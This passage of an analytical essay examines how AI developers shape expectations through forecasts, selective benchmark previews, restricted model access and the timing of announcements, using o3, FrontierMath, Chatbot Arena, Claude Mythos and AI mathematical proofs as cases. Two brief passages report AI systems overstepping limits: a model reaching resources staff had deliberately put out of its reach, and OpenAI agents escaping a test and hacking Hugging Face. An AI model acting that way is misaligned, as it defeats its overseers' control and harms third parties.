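Anthropic stood to benefit from its forecasts. In the submission that predicted powerful AI, it asked the government for tighter chip export controls and a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that Anthropic published its figure of 80% AI-written code around the time it filed to go public. Redwood Research drew attention to the same incentive, though it was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to admit that a forecast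 was wrong than by the error itself.

Amodei may have believed what he said even if he had a motive to exaggerate. Anthropic's spending could be a clue, and Patel asked him why a company that expected a country of geniuses so soon was not buying all the computing power it could. Amodei replied that he was surer of the technology than of how quickly customers would pay for it, and that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought a trillion dollars' worth of computing for 2027 and its revenue grew a year later than planned. That is a sound reason for restraint at a company then earning about $10 billion a year, so its spending reveals little about whether he privately expected less.

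### Near and distant goals

Developers might still set high expectations for distant goals and low ones for the next product, which would resemble the walk-down in analysts' forecasts. The table arranges the main cases by how far ahead the speaker was forecasting. It includes one forecast from Taylor's list, by Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser.

| Forecast | How far ahead | How it compared with the result |
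|---|---|---|
| Altman on GPT-5, August 2025 | At launch | Too high |
| Altman on GPT-4, January 2023 | Two months | Accurate, but left some people expecting too little |
| Amodei on AI-written code, March 2025 | Three to six months | Too high |
| OpenAI's research intern, October 2025 | 11 months | Met, by OpenAI's own definition |
| Schrittwieser on AI doing a full day's work alone by mid-2026 | About a year | Slightly low |
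| Musk on AI smarter than any human, 2024 | About a year | Too high |
| Anthropic on powerful AI, March 2025 | About two years | Partly met, probably too high |
| OpenAI on more significant discoveries from 2028, November 2025 | Two years or more | Too low |

Forecasts that looked further ahead were not consistently more inflated. Developers made their most inflated claim about a product on the day it launched, and the longest-range forecast was too low. What a forecast is about seems to matter more than how far ahead it looks. Developers were about right or too low on what models could do with well-defined problems, and too high on how much of people's work AI would take over or how generally superior it would be. Eight hand-picked cases can only hint at this, but honest forecasters would make this kind of error if AI advanced fastest where answers are easy to check.

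A true walk-down also requires one speaker to lower a forecast of the same event as it approaches. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI comes closest, having moved from early 2027 to somewhere between 2027 and 2029. So far this resembles only the innocent part of a walk-down. It would become guidance in the earnings sense only if Anthropic now named a date later than it privately expected. Expectations for GPT-5 rose instead, as Altman went from calling the model "okay" at Davos to comparing it to an expert in everything.

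## Showing some results and withholding others

Developers can also shape expectations without making predictions, by choosing what outsiders see. In a selective preview, a developer reveals some of what it knows about a model before general release but withholds something that would change people's estimate of the model. It may publish only the model's best scores, or leave out what those scores cost to achieve. It may announce what a model has achieved without giving outsiders access to it. Or it may give access only to a few chosen partners, so that everyone else depends on what they and the developer report.

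OpenAI's preview of o3, its announcement of a Millennium Prize proof and Anthropic's preview of Claude Mythos all raised expectations. What the companies said was largely true, but someone who relied on it to judge what to expect in ordinary use could still have been badly wrong. A developer could also deliberately lower expectations by previewing a weak result and withholding the strong ones.

### The o3 preview

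On 20 December 2024, the last of its twelve days of announcements, OpenAI presented o3. The model was not yet on sale, but OpenAI reported two remarkable scores for it.

One was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and language models had long failed. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, ran o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles, using two settings that OpenAI had chosen. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and 172 times the computing power.

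*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the benchmark's successor, put the cost of the higher score at about $20,000 a puzzle, compared with $200 for the cheaper setting. ARC Prize has since revised its own estimates to $4,560 and $26, using the prices of a later model. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5, so even on the lower estimate the record score cost about 900 times as much as human labour.

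The other score was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that o3 scored 25.2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told viewers that every model then available scored below 2%. He also said that o3 had reached its score "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*), which means that OpenAI let the model use a lot of computing on each problem. Specialists would have understood this qualification, but most other people would have remembered the 25%.

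OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and both organisations tested it within a week. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* cover the results.

| Benchmark | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% (six samples); 87.5% (1,024 samples) | 41% at low effort; 53% at medium effort |
| FrontierMath | Just over 25% | About 10% |

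The released o3 was a different model from the preview. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and that customers could not get as much computing per question as the preview had used. It had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not directly trained the released model on them. Those puzzles are meant for training, so OpenAI broke no rule. But ARC Prize never tested a version of the preview without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped.

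The retest itself could explain some of the gap. At medium effort, the released model returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked them wrong. If it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, still well below the cheaper preview's score. At high effort, it answered only 37 puzzles, too few for a fair score.

The preview was accurate and important evidence of what AI could do when cost was not a constraint, but its scores were about 1.5 to 2.5 times those of the product released four months later, depending on the benchmark and the setting. Even ARC Prize, which had urged caution, expected too much. In December, it said that o3 was not AGI and guessed that the model might score below 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, but the released model scored below 3%.

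### Who paid for the mathematics test

People trusted the FrontierMath score partly because they thought the test was independent. Epoch AI, a research institute, had announced the benchmark in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch AI revealed OpenAI's support only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its score.

The details came out in January, after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contributors had not known who was paying. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems, owned them and had their solutions. Epoch was still preparing another 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Under its contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. It had asked before the November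 launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to the LessWrong post that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several readers answered that training was not the main worry. Even without training on them, a developer that has the answers can test every experimental version of its model on the problems and keep whatever raises the score.

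The 25% score may still have been genuine. Epoch's lead mathematician thought it was, though he said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Epoch's test in April didn't settle the question, because the released model used less computing power. But BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score for o3. That score was close to what Epoch later measured, which suggests that the difference in computing power accounts for much of the gap.

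The test's scores were also less exact than they looked. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a major update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors affect every model, so o3's lead over its rivals is probably more reliable than the 25% figure.

OpenAI's secrecy changed what readers could reasonably conclude. A record score is strong evidence of ability when the developer has never seen the test, but a record on a test that the developer bought and could practise on needs checking first. In December, nobody outside OpenAI could check its score.

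### Publishing the best of many scores

Choosing which scores to publish can mislead people even if every score is genuine and comes from an outside evaluator. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from their games.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that the site let some companies test many variants of a model in private and publish the rating of only one. They counted 27 private variants tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten by Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

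"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment in which researchers submitted two identical copies of a model to Chatbot Arena under different names. One received a rating of 1,052 and the other 1,069, a difference due to chance in the voting. Four models from other developers ranked between them, so a developer that published only the higher rating would have gained four places without improving the model.

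The gain grows with the number of variants. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1,200. Each measured rating includes a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, which is roughly what the margins in the experiment imply. A single variant then has only about a 2% chance of scoring above 1,220, but the developer has nearly an even chance that at least one of the 27 will. On average, the best of the variants scores:

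1,200 + 10m

Here m depends only on the number of variants. If the errors are normally distributed, it is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The developer can therefore expect to publish a rating of 1,220 for a model whose true rating is 1,200.

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine, and users get that part if the developer releases the winner. The rest is luck, which would disappear in a new round of voting on the winner alone. But Singh and colleagues warn that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one on sale.

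Readers could correct for the selection if they knew how many variants the developer had tried. A published rating of 1,220 indicates a true rating of about 1,220 if the developer tried one variant, and about 1,200 if it tried 27 equal ones. Without the number, readers are in the position Dye described, where outsiders don't know whether there is anything more to disclose. A developer that wanted to look weak to a regulator could instead report the worst of the 27, which would understate its model's rating by 20 points on average.

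The researchers could not see the ratings of Meta's private variants, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. They also report inconsistent results for their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But the experiment with identical copies does not depend on the simulation or on anyone's motives, and it is enough to show that the best of several ratings is biased.

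### A proof from a model nobody could use

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Altman asked people in an interview for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* to "take our word for it" that far more capable models were coming soon. He may have been right, but nobody could check, and he could have said the same if he had been wrong.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" had solved one of the six Millennium Prize Problems then open. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. The model proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

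The official Navier-Stokes problem comes in four versions, two of which allow an outside force on the fluid, provided the force is smooth. Some people were at first unsure whether a proof involving an outside force counted, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called this the question on which everything else depended. Charles Fefferman, the Princeton mathematician who wrote the official description, said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

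The problem is therefore solved, but the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognised the solution. Besides the two-year wait, the institute requires publication in an approved outlet and broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

A proof like this is a much more credible signal than a demonstration. OpenAI published it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about, but that is far easier than checking the whole argument. Nobody has to trust OpenAI that the proof is correct, and rivals with a strong incentive to find a mistake can look for one.

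A proof also establishes its theorem even if the model failed 99 times before finding it. A benchmark score, by contrast, can be high because the developer picked a lucky run. Viewers will similarly overestimate a model if its developer films 100 attempts at a task and shows only the best.

For the same reason, a proof gives little idea of how often the model fails. OpenAI set the model on all six open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." One in six isn't a fair estimate of the success rate either, because OpenAI moved agents off the other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. It did not say how far the agents had got on those problems.

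The effort was also far beyond what a customer could buy. About 10,000 agents worked at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. They produced about 130 billion tokens (the fragments of words in which language models read and write). An OpenAI researcher put the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Work on the other problems took another 170 billion tokens, which OpenAI said produced one further success, on the related equations for fluids without friction. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the total, since developers seldom reveal how much computation their failed attempts use. But a reader still could not tell what the model would do for an ordinary subscriber in an hour.

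It is harder to judge how much the model did unaided. OpenAI's staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem and used another AI system to pass useful ideas between groups. The solution built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed over several years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on closely related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts the pair had kept in its coding tool. OpenAI said that nobody had looked at their work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The proof would still be valid if the model had learned from the drafts, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can find ideas of its own.

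OpenAI used the announcement to raise expectations, not lower them. It had begun training the model on 28 August and told the public about it 11 days later, while training was still under way. With GPT-4, it had waited until seven months after training ended. One stated aim of the announcement was to tell people "what to expect from upcoming models", and anyone who raised their forecasts for AI in mathematics that day was soon proved right.

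### Access for a chosen few

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described the model's abilities in detail but let only selected organisations use it. Eleven of them, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia, joined Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 organisations had access in all, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Anthropic's terms limited their use of the model to security work.

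Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. In 83.1% of cases in one test, the model reproduced a known flaw and showed on its first attempt that the flaw could be exploited. Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

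Outsiders could check only a small share of the flaws. Understanding AI reported that about 99% were still unrepaired, so publishing them would have helped criminals. That was a good reason to withhold them, but it meant readers had to take the total on trust. The total was also not very precise. Anthropic announced thousands of flaws, while Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands".

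The evidence that outsiders could examine mostly supports Anthropic. The software's developers have since repaired the 27-year-old flaw, which confirms that it was real without relying on anyone's scoring. The partners could test the model on their own code, and Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic in AI, had little reason to protect the company from embarrassment. METR, also an outside group, estimated that the model could manage 16-hour tasks. But METR was measuring general software work, so its estimate supports the claim of a large advance better than it supports any particular claim about hacking.

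The claims encouraged people to expect more than Anthropic had shown. A model that finds a flaw in every major browser can't necessarily break into all of them, and the Firefox test covered only one of that browser's defences. Anthropic also openly reported some weaknesses, including in the system card that programmers who worked with the model step by step found it slow and saw less benefit from it.

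The claims about what the model did in tests seem accurate, but the headlines made it sound more immediately dangerous than the tests could show. Nothing suggests that Anthropic understated the model's abilities, though it may have led people to expect too little from competitors. Graham expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months, but the same Axios article reported that OpenAI was already finalising one for a small group of customers. By August, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

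### Whether the warning was an advertisement

Calling a model "too dangerous to release" is also very good advertising. It costs nothing and implies that the model is more powerful than anything a rival sells. Anthropic filed to go public later in 2026, and investors who believed that it had a uniquely powerful model would pay more for its shares. People also remembered that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 over fears that turned out to be exaggerated.

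Anthropic may have given up very little by holding the model back. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and that the company was already limiting customers' use at busy times because it lacked computing power. It therefore had little capacity to sell a model that needed even more. Scarcity also helped it charge a high price.

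Graham himself weakened the story of a last-minute sacrifice when he told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. He said the company chose the limited launch after a smaller group tried the model and gave "overwhelmingly clear" feedback. But in the draft announcement that leaked in March, Anthropic had warned that the model would be "very expensive for our customers to use", so the company evidently expected to sell it to some customers.

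Other facts don't fit the charge well. A company that only wanted to impress investors would not have told them that rivals might catch up within six months. It would also have had little reason to publish accounts of a few dozen incidents in which its own model behaved recklessly, sometimes by getting into resources that staff had deliberately put out of its reach. Anthropic also briefed government agencies, which would be a risky way to advertise because it might lead to regulation of the company. When it released a model of the same class in June, it added safeguards against the uses it had warned about.

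Anthropic withheld the model and the details of unrepaired flaws, as a company worried about safety would. Publishing the impressive totals fit an interest in publicity, but it also served a safety purpose, because software makers had to know that they should hurry. The warning was probably both sincere and good for business. Outsiders should discount the claims they could not check, namely the total number of flaws and how easily an attacker could use them.

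The argument over motives widened in September, when leaders of several AI companies called for the whole field to slow down. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores replied that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. This is a better objection than the complaint that warnings attract attention, because audits would let outsiders check the warnings. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

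Some employees' warnings are hard to dismiss as marketing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that week that he was leaving Anthropic, and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Resigning is expensive, and publicly saying that your employer has no adequate plan is unlikely to raise its share price. But these fears are about future systems, and do not show whether the company's claims about a particular model are exact.

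## The timing of releases and announcements

Developers also choose when outsiders learn about their work. A well-timed result can help a company raise money or draw attention away from a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that they choose their dates and tone for safety reasons.

### What developers have written about timing

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the company's worry that launching GPT-4 would set off a race in which developers lowered their safety standards and advanced AI arrived sooner. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the model's launch date, publicity and sales method would affect measurable signs of such a race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce the risk. OpenAI added that its recent launches, presumably including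 ChatGPT, suggested that quiet publicity may do little when people can easily try a new capability themselves.

Quieter publicity manages expectations by keeping rivals from getting excited about what is possible. It differs from lowballing because the company doesn't have to forecast less than it believes. But the passage supports one assumption of the payoff model, that developers think high expectations hurt them by spurring rivals on.

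The forecasters' advice partly suited OpenAI commercially. A company with a finished model gains if its rivals are slow to chase it, and it loses little by keeping its publicity quiet. Another six months without selling GPT-4 would have been expensive, though, and OpenAI launched the model in March 2023 without waiting that long. It had already spent six months on safety work, which it said was partly because of the risk of a race. Altman's attempt in January 2023 to calm speculation about GPT-4 would fit a quiet strategy, but he may only have been tired of the rumours.

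Anthropic had gone further with its first model, the original Claude. It trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began to offer Claude to customers once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. The company also generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable, and it aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities." Forecasters in the summer of 2022 therefore lacked evidence that would probably have raised their estimates.

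But in the same document, Anthropic predicted that AI might match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade, and admitted that this view might sound "implausible or grandiose". A company trying to keep expectations low would not have published that. However, Anthropic published it only in March 2023, after ChatGPT had already alarmed many people.

Anthropic's early caution is hard for a leading company to maintain, because such a company could wait a long time for public models to catch up. By the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic was announcing what the model could do while withholding the model itself.

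OpenAI has also used safety to argue for releasing models early and often. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. This stated concern is broader than not wanting to shock the public.

This argument conflicts with the forecasters' advice to delay. Suppose AI's abilities grow by one point a month. A developer that releases a model every month gives the public twelve small steps, while one that waits until December gives it a single jump of twelve points. Waiting may slow rivals, but everyone else must then adjust to a year's progress at once. OpenAI allowed for a change of policy if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. More recently, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* called for an organisation that would let the world act together, including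 by slowing frontier development when necessary.

A developer can reasonably cite safety as a reason to release a model early or to release it late. Because the developer can use safety to justify almost any date, outsiders learn little about its motives from that justification alone.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI first deliberately delayed a release in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to generate fake news. Some researchers thought this wise and others called it a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI began releasing progressively larger versions in May and released the full model in November, when the feared harms had still not appeared. The engineer Chip Huyen doubted at the time that the staged release had helped much, because others could easily replicate the work,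 but thought it might set a useful precedent.

Six years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the company's "outsized caution" with GPT-2 to its earlier belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, objected that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was just what the company now recommended (Fortune, 2025). He and OpenAI agreed that the company had feared misuse when it delayed the release.

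Whatever its purpose, the delay did not lower expectations. OpenAI had said publicly that its model wrote well enough to be dangerous, and many people concluded that the model was more capable than it was.

### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

The Astra delay of August 2026 was similar in this respect, because OpenAI announced the possible danger along with the delay. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety work. When the company announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, it said the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first.

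OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. He also considered the effort legitimate. OpenAI and Anthropic were also going through a voluntary federal review. The government had not published the review's details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the timetable OpenAI chose itself.

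The delay probably cost OpenAI considerable revenue. *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that soon after Astra's release on 3 September, it accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expense-management company, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. A few weeks of such sales is a lot to give up for publicity, although OpenAI may have recovered some of them later from customers who had waited.

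While OpenAI was warning about Astra, Anthropic took the opposite tone. It released new versions of Fable and Mythos that would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Both companies were then preparing to go public, and Axios expected them to keep switching between optimism and caution as they tried to satisfy investors and governments. But on 12 September, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not go public that year, because concerns about AI safety made it a bad time.

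In September, five days after launching Astra, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof and the stronger model behind it. This gave customers a reason to wait instead of buying Astra, so the timing was poor if OpenAI meant the announcements to sell Astra.

### Anthropic before its share offering

On the day Altman ruled out a listing, Amodei published an essay writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A week later, Reuters reported, citing three sources, that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra's momentum before its own share offering. Some investors had told Reuters that they were reconsidering Anthropic's position as the leading seller of AI to businesses, while others did not think Astra was a serious threat. Anthropic declined to comment.

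This is less hypocritical than it looks, because Amodei had called for slower improvement, and a company can release a model it has already trained without improving anything further. But a release also pushes rivals to go faster, as OpenAI had feared with GPT-4. Reuters was also describing a discussion, not a decision, and one source said Anthropic was evaluating the model's safety as part of it.

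If the sources were right, competition and the share offering influenced Anthropic's thinking about when to release a model. The sources were anonymous, but their account is better evidence of commercial timing than any pattern of dates. It isn't evidence of lowballing, since a company that brings forward an impressive model is trying to raise expectations. Some investors had wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, according to a report in The Information that Axios cited, so he wasn't simply telling investors what they wanted to hear.

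### The Riemann proof and the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The next day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found. Within hours Chu, a PhD student, called the announcement "conveniently timed from a financial standpoint" in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position* (2026).

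Alpöge said he made the discovery late on the Sunday before the listing and messaged Amodei to ask about "my ability to announce", according to *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne. Anthropic did not reply to the agency's request for comment. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said "I just could not live if I waited even longer", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026).

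US securities law restricts publicity that could help a company sell its shares during an offering, which is probably why he asked. If so, the offering does explain the date, but innocently. Alpöge was desperate to share his result but held it until the shares were trading.

He also had a reason not to wait much longer. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the timeline in Alpöge's announcement starts with a result OpenAI published on 6 October and ends with the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Other mathematicians could have built on OpenAI's result and reached the proof first.

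Alpöge may already have expected success before that Sunday. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. At that speed, the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof would have taken about two weeks, but Alpöge published them five days after the discovery. Claude may have worked faster this time, or Alpöge may have dated the discovery from when the computer accepted the proof. He may also have begun the Lean version while parts of the argument were still missing. Dated records of the work would show which explanation is right.

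If Anthropic had wanted the proof to help it raise money, it would have gained more by announcing it earlier. It had already sold its new shares at $83 each, so Friday's announcement couldn't change what it received for them. A higher price afterwards would have benefited existing shareholders, including many of its staff, but the proof appeared just after the market closed for the weekend, as Marcus (2026) points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. By the following Tuesday the shares had fallen as low as $76, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*. Anyone who had counted on the proof to keep the price up would have been disappointed, though other bad news was also pushing the market down, so the fall doesn't show that investors ignored the proof.

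The rest of that Friday's news also looks unplanned. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) observes that the Riemann proof overshadowed what would otherwise have been huge news. A publicity department would have held one of the two results for another week.

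Alpöge wrote to Amodei four days before Anthropic's shares began trading, so the chief executive may have known about a historic result when the people buying the shares did not. The date therefore raises the concern that Anthropic withheld good news from investors, which is almost the opposite of the charge that it used the proof to impress them.

### How much a coincidence proves

If Alpöge's account is wrong or incomplete and an outsider has only the two dates to go on, how suspicious the timing is depends on how often Anthropic makes major announcements.

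Anthropic made six announcements in eight weeks in the summer of 2026. On 20 July, during the football World Cup final, Alpöge posted that Claude had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*. In August, Anthropic announced a paper on the distribution of prime numbers written by an unreleased version of Claude, which Scientific American covered in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. On 14 August, it published the risk report that disclosed Model 2. Quanta Magazine dates another of Alpöge's results, on the six-dimensional sphere, to 23 August. The new versions of Fable and Mythos followed, and then the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem by 13 September.

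Take one every ten days as a round figure, and suppose that the announcements come at random. On average, a period of w days then contains w/10 of them, and the chance that it contains at least one is:

1 − e^(−w/10)

The window from three days before a given date to three days after it is seven days long, so the chance that it includes a major announcement is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%. A company that ignored the calendar would therefore produce such a match about half the time.

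| What counts as a match | Length of the period | Chance of at least one announcement |
|---|---|---|
| The next day only | 1 day | 10% |
| Within one day either way | 3 days | 26% |
| Within three days either way | 7 days | 50% |
| Within a week either way | 15 days | 78% |

The Riemann proof matches even the first row, but the 10% figure applies only to someone who had decided beforehand to count only the day after the listing. Most people who found the date suspicious would have been at least as suspicious if Alpöge had published two days before the listing, so one of the lower rows applies to them.

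Anthropic also had more than one sensitive date. If critics would have noticed a match with any of four widely separated dates, such as a rival's launch or a congressional hearing, the chance of at least one match within three days rises to 94%. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share offering on 1 June, according to Octagon AI's *When will Anthropic officially announce an IPO?*, so a critic could have linked anything it announced over nearly six months to the offering.

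The calculation can also overstate the chance of a coincidence. If announcements tend to come in pairs, as they did on 20 November, there are fewer separate days for a match, and the 50% falls to about 30%. The Riemann proof was also more important than most announcements. If Anthropic produced a result of that importance once a year, the chance of one landing within three days of the listing would be about 2%. On that assumption there is reason to doubt that the date was pure chance, but Alpöge's explanation doesn't rely on chance for the last five days, and requires only that he happened to finish shortly before the listing.

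### What a proper test would compare

To test whether developers time their announcements, a researcher would first choose the companies and the period, and decide what counts as a major announcement without looking at the dates. The researcher would then list dates that matter to the companies but are hard for them to move, such as legislative hearings and votes. If announcements were more common around those dates than in the rest of the year, that would be evidence of timing.

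Checking twenty sensitive dates, rather than one, might show whether a company times its announcements around them. If each date had a 50% chance of a match, a company that ignored the calendar would match about ten, and would match 15 or more only about 2% of the time. To allow for clustered announcements, the researcher could shift all the sensitive dates by a few weeks, count the matches again, and repeat this many times. If the company is timing its announcements, the real dates should produce more matches than nearly all the shifted ones.

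Rivals' releases are harder to interpret. If OpenAI and Anthropic each made one major announcement every ten days and paid no attention to each other, they would still announce something on the same day three or four times a year. They may also release models close together for reasons unrelated to publicity, such as getting new chips at the same time. To tell whether one company was responding to another, a researcher would need to know when each model was ready. A release the day after a rival's launch would be suspicious if the model had been ready for two months, but not if the company had finished testing it that morning.

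The same records would distinguish the possible motives for delay. A developer worried about safety should take longer to release models with dangerous abilities, whatever its finances. One managing investors' expectations should release good results faster than usual before raising money and hold back disappointing ones until afterwards. One that wanted to beat low expectations would keep its best results until outsiders had settled on a modest forecast. Announcements whose timing depends on someone else's calendar would make a useful comparison. For example, OpenAI could not have reported its olympiad result before the contestants sat the exam, so it had much less control over that date than over the launch of Astra.

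## What developers' signals do to forecasts

The comparison with earnings guidance holds only if AI forecasters respond to developers as stock analysts respond to companies. The best available test is a survey that happened to be open when OpenAI previewed o3.

### Before and after the o3 preview

The website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, surveyed people on how far AI would advance in 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 during the survey, on 20 December. The organisers later ranked 413 of the respondents for accuracy. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of these had answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

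The change was large on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where the best score before o3 was 2%. Epoch AI analysed the survey a year later and found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the preview and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The result was 40.7%, so the median had risen from roughly 10% to roughly 50%. The earlier forecast was out of date before 2025 began, because o3 had already scored about 24%.

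Later respondents were generally more bullish on the other questions too. The table gives the medians for everyone who answered.

| Question | Best figure respondents had | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%; 24% after the preview | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%; 71.7% after the preview | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60; 0.61 after the preview | 1.1 | 1.13 |
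| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

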